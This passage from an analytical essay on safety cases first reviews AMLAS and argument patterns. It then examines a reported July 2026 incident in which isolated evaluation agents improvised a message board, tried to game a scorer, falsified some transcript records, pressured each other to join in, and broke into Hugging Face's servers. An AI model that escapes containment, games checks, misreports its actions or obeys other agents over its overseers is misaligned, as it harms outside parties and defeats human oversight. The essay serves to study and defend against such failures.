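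The group judged its own safety case in workshops, and the journal's reviewers then examined it. York's researchers gave the group a workshop on AMLAS but did not write the case, so Paterson and colleagues welcome it as impartial evidence of the method's potential benefits and limitations. The case was hard to publish because the companies were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability. This reluctance may help explain why outsiders see so few real safety cases.

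Medical applications exposed different problems. One such application, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Paterson and colleagues report that the hardest part was defining the scope and the safety requirements. Clinicians, safety engineers and machine-learning developers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the software's recommendations could lead to them.

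After a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer was deployed, it was found to have a hazard that its designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify a tissue sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map of the sample. This discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis. A test that scored only the classification would have counted such a case as a success. The danger depended on how a doctor might use the map, so testing the software alone would be unlikely to reveal it.

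Paterson and colleagues conclude that these and other applications, including a wildfire alert system, provide some evidence that AMLAS is applicable in several sectors. The evidence supports this modest claim. They also note that machine-learning developers often ask whether the technology is safe instead of whether the wider system is, a weakness that is especially important for emergent behaviour. AMLAS therefore has to be combined with whole-system guidance such as SACE. How to choose precise metrics for safety requirements remains an open question, as it does for the cloakroom's limits.

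### Catalogues, reviews and a workshop

Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz (2017), in *Assurance Case Patterns On-line Catalogue*, analysed 31 sources and selected 45 patterns, which they entered into an online tool. They left out patterns tied to one industry unless the source explained how to use them elsewhere. When two patterns were similar, they kept the more general one.

Two of the sources, which supplied 18 of the 45 patterns, gave only the structure of the argument, without the written description that Kelly and McDermid considered necessary. Collecting the patterns in one place makes them easier to copy, but an engineer who copies one of these 18 will still lack its description.

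Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz tried their catalogue on an existing safety case for a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves doses of painkiller. Kansas State University had written the case for the US Food and Drug Administration as an example for manufacturers. It had about 750 elements and used no patterns explicitly. One researcher looked for places where patterns would fit, the other reviewed the choices, and they then restructured those parts of the argument.

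One pattern required definitions of the pump's intended use and intended environment, which the original case had not stated explicitly. This improvement was worthwhile because a pump that is safe on a supervised ward might not be safe in a patient's home. The trial also comes closer to a comparison than the other case reports do, since the same argument exists with and without patterns. But Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz, who had compiled the catalogue, judged the improvement themselves. They wanted to know whether they could use the patterns in a large argument, and did not measure whether other readers found more faults in one version than the other. A careful second reading without the patterns might also have exposed the missing definitions.

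Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) searched five databases and followed up related papers for *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*. They selected 92 studies published between January 2003 and October 2023. The number of papers rose from about four a year in 2009–2013 to about eight a year in 2014–2018, with a peak of 12 in 2014. Recent papers increasingly deal with machine learning and ethics.

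The University of York had 65 authors in the sample, and the next institution, the German research institute fortiss, had 22. York's researchers developed much of the field, which explains their prominence but also means that many of the people who study patterns have a stake in them. The most cited paper, with 206 citations in December 2023, was the 2011 proposal by Hawkins and his co-authors to separate safety arguments from confidence arguments. Citations show that other researchers found an idea useful in their own papers, but they are weak evidence that it helped an engineer find a hazard. Only one of the 16 most cited papers is described in its title as an evaluation of argument patterns, although titles are a crude guide to content.

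The literature also gives conflicting impressions of how often people use patterns. Odu and colleagues refer to their wide use, and Szczygielska and Jarzębowicz write that practitioners in various industries use them widely. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, find that people have reported very little reuse, especially between organisations, mainly because so few publish their experience. Both could be true if companies reuse patterns privately. The review of 92 studies cannot settle this because it excludes technical reports and anything without peer review, which would rule out most company records.

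Another way to judge patterns is by what safety case assessors need. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop in Manchester in September 2024. Six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power, railways and aviation, each gave a talk. The participants then discussed inspection robots for railways, nuclear sites, underwater structures and fires.

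They wanted evidence from both simulation and physical tests, covering normal operation and the robot's behaviour after a failure. They also expected a safety case to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and to show that a human operator could intervene when needed. The amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's task. A cloakroom team could use this list to check whether its pattern had a place for everything a regulator might ask for. For example, the requirement for one trained person to monitor 5 to 20 robots would need evidence that this person could stop a developing blockage.

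The organisers grouped the answers by theme to keep them anonymous, so a reader can't tell how many of the six bodies wanted a given kind of evidence or whether any disagreed. The participants did not try out an argument pattern, but the organisers hope to develop reusable ones later.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, the *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. It also found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had undermined their work.

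The accident proves that an organisation can complete a safety case and still overlook a fatal hazard. It also shows that when everyone already believes the system is safe, they can come to treat the safety case as paperwork and a gap in it as a clerical matter instead of a possible danger. A cloakroom team whose robots had worked at a hundred small events without an injury could easily make the same mistake before its first large concert.

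One accident can't show how often safety cases fail, or whether a different method would have done better. Inquiries follow disasters, so they examine safety cases that failed. If engineers find a leaking pipe while writing a safety case and replace it, there is no accident to investigate. After a failure, a critic can say that safety cases encourage paperwork, and a defender can reply that this one was badly done. To decide between them, researchers would need to know how often competent engineers produce bad safety cases under ordinary commercial pressure, and whether the same engineers would do better with another method.

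### The debate over empirical support

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins judge that there is "little empirical evidence" of what benefits safety cases deliver. All three work at York, and Hawkins also helped write the software pattern catalogue, which states that case studies had demonstrated its effectiveness. They have good reason to want safety cases to succeed, so their criticism is harder to dismiss.

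The main earlier study that Habli and colleagues discuss is by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), who extracted seven claims made for assurance cases, including that they organise information more effectively than conventional methods. The results rested on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own experience. Habli and colleagues regard accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes, because such a project might have been safe due to experienced engineers, a generous budget or a strict regulator.

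They do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Researchers lack comparable projects, funding for empirical work and access to confidential cases, and most other safety activities suffer from the same lack of evidence. They think the useful question is how safety cases compare with the alternatives for a particular kind of system, not whether safety cases have any effect at all, because writing one costs money that a company could have spent on more testing or a better design.

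As an example, Habli and colleagues sketch a study of airborne software with three forms of assurance: a structured safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that the DO-178C aviation guidelines call for. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well the engineers understood the ways software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years.

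Habli and colleagues hypothesise that the benefit of a more rigorous safety argument may depend on how novel the system is. It might make almost no difference for software that controls an ordinary aircraft's wheel brakes, but reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway. If they are right, anyone judging by evidence from familiar systems would underestimate the value of safety cases for swarms, but this would not show that any particular argument pattern helps.

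A study based on safety events would be difficult, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that a system without a safety case has one software-related safety event every five years on average, that a safety case halves this rate, and that events are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow nearly 50 projects with safety cases and nearly 50 without for five years. The projects would also have to be similar, and the researchers would have to decide which ones got a safety case, which few companies and even fewer regulators would agree to.

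Habli and colleagues therefore recommend observing safety cases in real projects as a more practical option. They distinguish such studies from illustrative examples, which can explain how a method works but do not show that it would work elsewhere. By this standard, the avionics trial and the prostate cancer system are the most informative of the applications above, because both concern real products. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, the painkiller pump is a generic example, and the Wildcat argument was not developed as far as the evidence.

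The newest references in their paper date from 2020, so their judgement does not cover later work. SMIRK and the deployment of the prostate cancer system add examples of AMLAS in use, but neither their teams nor Paterson and colleagues report comparing AMLAS with another method. These examples make it more credible that engineers can follow AMLAS, but they do not show whether it produces a safer system than equally careful work without it.

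### How much of this concerns emergent behaviour

None of the applications above tests a pattern on emergent behaviour. SMIRK's simulated world contains one car and at most one pedestrian. The avionics and medical arguments each concern a single product or component. None of the 45 patterns in the online catalogue mentions emergence or swarms in its title, although one concerns the effects of other components.

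The Wildcat came closest, because it belonged to a group that also included an unmanned aircraft and ground control units. Researchers had already analysed the hazards of the whole group, but the pattern argument covered only one hazard of one vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues do record an interaction in which stopping the vehicle after 30 seconds without GPS makes it less likely to hit something, but may cause the accompanying aircraft to lose track of it.

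A rule that is sensible for one robot could cause problems in a swarm. Suppose cloakroom robots had to stop whenever they lost track of their position for 30 seconds. If they all relied on the same radio beacons and the beacons failed, the whole swarm would stop at once, including any robots in front of an exit. An engineer could complete a separate safety argument for each robot without noticing this, because every robot would be meeting its requirement.

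### Testing a pattern against a checklist

Researchers could test patterns on this kind of problem without waiting for accidents. They could write documents for a cloakroom swarm and plant several gaps in them, such as a limit that ignores where robots stop, or a shared cause of failure. Some teams of engineers would build a safety argument with the requirements pattern. Others would spend the same time with a one-page checklist, because a comparison with unguided teams would show only that some guidance is better than none. Assessors who did not know which method a team had used would count the gaps it had found.

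Such an experiment would be much smaller than a study of safety events. If half the teams with a checklist noticed a particular gap and 80% of those with a pattern did, about 40 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply to short exercises on invented documents, and teams under commercial pressure might behave differently. It would still answer a question that the case reports can't. The experimenters could include both gaps in the requirements for one robot and gaps that appear only when many robots interact, since a pattern might help teams find only the first type.

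Researchers could use the same documents to test language models that fill in patterns. Scoring a model on how closely its argument resembles an expert's would mostly measure structure and vocabulary, and a model could get those right while repeating the planted gaps. Counting the gaps it reports would be more informative.

Researchers often treat the manual work of writing a safety case as a weakness, but Habli and colleagues suggest that it may help engineers understand their system better. A model could produce an equally good document and leave the engineers knowing no more than before, so judging the document alone might miss part of what a safety case is for. The experimenters could check what each team has learned by taking the finished argument away and asking where the team's robots are most likely to block an exit.

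## Observations of interacting language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. Developers often run thousands at once. Testing one agent alone may not show how a group will behave, because each agent may react to what the others have done.

Agents are harder to bound than robots, though. Cloakroom robots exchange positions and states, so an engineer can list the kinds of message they might receive. Agents can write anything to each other, including requests, arguments and deadlines. A robot also keeps the same rules whatever its neighbours do, whereas an agent may read a message and begin working towards something else. Fifty robots with a known top speed can do only so much harm in a minute, however bad their rules are. The harm an agent can do depends mostly on its permissions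 and on the software that enforces them, and a capable agent can find faults in that software.

York did not design AMLAS for language-model agents. Paterson and colleagues note that they are concerned primarily with traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and not with generative models such as large language models. AERoS covers only groups of robots. An engineer who applied the requirements pattern to agents would be using both methods beyond their intended scope, and an incident in July 2026 shows where the argument would have failed.

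### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

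The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report.

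On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a request for help on a shared internal service, and other agents found it. Within hours, more than 50 were using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. On 11 July, agents began breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

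Nobody had designed the group's organisation. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents developed conventions for asking each other to wait or stop, but sometimes ignored them. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. METR describes "recruiters" that looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

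OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of how a goal could pass from one agent to another. An agent recognised that it should not attack Hugging Face's real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. In at least one case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset and another explicitly refused.

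The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters when writing a requirement to prevent a repeat. Keeping solutions off outside websites would remove much of the attraction for agents that wanted solutions, but it would have less effect on agents that were trying to understand the scorer.

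A second disagreement is about whether the records of the agents' actions are accurate. METR found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done, although all the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempted manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It is hard to see how both can be right. METR also had to rely on language models, which it calls "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. A team that cites transcripts in a safety case would need to show that the agents under test could not falsify them.

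### Isolation in the requirements pattern

Engineers could have used the requirements pattern to argue that the ExploitGym evaluation would not harm anyone outside OpenAI, although OpenAI did not make this argument. The obvious strategy would be to argue agent by agent that each one stays in its sandbox, cannot reach the internet and works only on its own task. The engineers would include isolation as part of the test environment, in the context attached to the satisfaction claim.

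Paterson and colleagues point out that a safety argument holds only when its contexts hold. Every result about a lone agent would have depended on isolation, so once the message board existed, those results would have described a different system from the one OpenAI was running. The ExploitGym scores also depended on isolation because they were supposed to measure what one agent could do. If an agent passed after reading the board, its score would have reflected what the group knew.

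Isolation also should not have been treated as a context, because the agents could change the conditions of their own test. The size of a hall can safely be a context for the cloakroom because the robots cannot move the walls. Isolation should therefore have been a claim with its own evidence, including attempts by capable agents to break it, and engineers would have had to keep checking it during the run.

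There was already evidence against the claim. OpenAI's agents had first built a message board during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board they had improvised on the same service. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked some of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

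OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or realise how significant the communication was. In a safety case, the May observation would have been a defeater for the isolation claim, and somebody would have had to answer it before testing continued. It is uncertain whether a written argument would have changed the outcome, since people can dismiss a defeater as easily as an alert, and the staff who responded in June let the run continue even though they knew about the board.

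The technical report calls the incident an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That seems generous, because although the combination may have been unexpected, each part of it was present before the evaluation restarted. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. OpenAI wanted the models to be persistent, and agents had already exchanged messages in this way in May.

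A deeper gap in the agent-by-agent argument is that it does not cover the agents as a group. Kelly and McDermid's function-by-function pattern requires the engineer to show either that the parts do not interact or that their interactions are not hazardous. Isolation supports only the first option, so when it failed, there was no argument that the interactions were not hazardous. For agents that can attack their own sandbox, a stronger argument would support both options, so that contact between agents would not immediately become an attack. OpenAI could not rely on isolation everywhere anyway, because it trains some of its agents to share work through an approved tool.

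### Three requirements for a group of agents

The requirements below are illustrations, with invented limits. They concern the group, as the cloakroom's limit on stationary robots does.

| Requirement | Metric and limit | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs communicate only through approved channels | Number of items that one run writes and another reads, on any shared service: zero | Agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
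| Requests from other agents do not lead a group outside its tasks | Share of test groups in which any agent acts on such a request: below 1%, with 95% confidence | About 700 agents joined the attack |
| Operators can stop the whole group quickly | Time from the first action against an outside system to the last action by any agent in contact with the attacker: under 10 minutes | The attack on Hugging Face went on from 11 to 13 July |

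The first metric would miss any channel that nobody had thought to monitor. METR found that the agents also used other, less important message boards. A count of zero on the known services would therefore be weak evidence unless the team had also searched hard for unknown channels, for example by asking capable agents to pass a message.

For the second requirement, the team would have to count groups instead of agents. If 1,200 agents read the same board, one persuasive message can change the behaviour of hundreds, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200. By the calculation used earlier for collision-free days, showing that fewer than 1% of groups go wrong would take 299 independent group runs without a failure. With tens of thousands of agents in each run, this could be very expensive. Smaller groups would cost less, but a result for ten agents might not hold for 10,000, just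 as the alpha algorithm worked with two robots and failed with three.

The ten-minute limit needs a justification based on harm. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That may be realistic for people who have to wake up and read a transcript, but it may still be too long to be safe. The 30 minutes also start when the alert reaches staff, rather than when the first agent misbehaves. In July, OpenAI's monitoring picked up the activity on the 19th, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

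### What tests of single agents could have predicted

A behaviour too rare to appear in most tests of single agents can still be likely in a large group. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 leaves a note for others when it gets stuck. A team that tests 1,000 agents one at a time has about a 10% chance of seeing a note, while a team that runs 20,000 together has about an 86% chance. Testing more agents individually would reveal the notes but not how other agents respond to them, because an agent tested alone never finds another agent's note.

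The July incident provides some evidence that the group did more than its members could have done separately. METR lists milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One was learning about the scorer, which some agents made possible by setting up automatic signals to send back information after they had submitted their work and stopped running. A lone agent could not have used this information because it would have stopped running before the information arrived. This is a problem for safety cases that rest on what a model cannot do. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, relied on tests of the model's own stealth and awareness of its situation, but a group might complete a task that none of its members could complete alone.

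METR cautions that the difficulty of some milestones is hard to judge without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. The agents looked for a general way to get past the scorer but never found one.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. These agents were a selected group, and probably more willing than most to join an attack when others ask, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. Most of those had been probing their surroundings because they could not solve their tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

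OpenAI has since built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging about those safeguards, but it doesn't compare lone agents with groups. If a 100-fold reduction also applied to the notes in the invented example, the chance of at least one note among 20,000 agents would fall from 86% to 2%, but across 50 such runs it would rise back to 63%.

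Researchers would need an experiment to find out what communication adds. They could give the same model the same tasks in three conditions: alone, with a shared board for ordinary notes, and with a board on which some agents ask for help outside the task. They would randomly assign groups to the conditions, use mock external systems, and count the groups in which any agent attacks one. If the first condition gave a good estimate of the other two, tests of single agents would have predicted the group result. Researchers cannot determine this from the July records, which contain no comparable groups without a board. METR could not rerun the events either, because it had no access to the internal model that drove the attack. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers had no access to it either.

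### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and deployment as releasing it to users or applying it to real-world tasks. The ExploitGym runs fit neither definition well, because OpenAI ran them to measure what its models could do, not to train or release them. A company that wrote one safety case for training and another for deployment could have left such tests out of both.

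In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) called the debate about safety cases "nascent". OpenAI's guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, are dated 28 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. They call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". OpenAI is referring to complexity that arises as models become more capable. Interaction between agents is a separate source of complexity, which a company could create by running more copies of a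 model it already has.

*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover alignment training (teaching models to act as intended), containment and monitoring. They advise developers to stop rewarding models for cheating, to attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and to check every service that a model could access during training. The last is the most relevant to what happened in July, because the agents' message board was on a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

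They also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards. This would be useful, but by 13 July METR had seen no sign that the agents could change old entries in their transcripts. Some agents had instead managed to get false entries recorded in the first place, and tamper-proof storage would preserve those entries.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers should review a run's safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. It also says that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. An automatic pause would help with the third requirement in the table above if it covered every agent in contact with the one that caused the alert. The vetoes are a real constraint, but the reviewers named in the report all work for the developer, so the guidelines would reduce confirmation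 bias less than an outside review would.

None of these measures amounts to a claim about how a group of agents behaves. Older templates address interaction better. Kelly and McDermid's pattern has a branch about it, and Adelard's templates for autonomous systems list interactions between systems as one thing that can invalidate requirements.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) comes closer. By then the company had introduced safety cases into its own process and concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Teams of its strongest models now repeatedly try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. Failed attempts to communicate would be direct evidence that agents in separate runs do not interact, but would not show what the agents would do if a later attempt succeeded. OpenAI said in August that it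 was building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If it tested the models in groups, the results could support the other claim, that contact between agents is not hazardous.

The newest proposal returns to measuring one model at a time. On 30 November, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and is the same whether a company runs one copy or 20,000.
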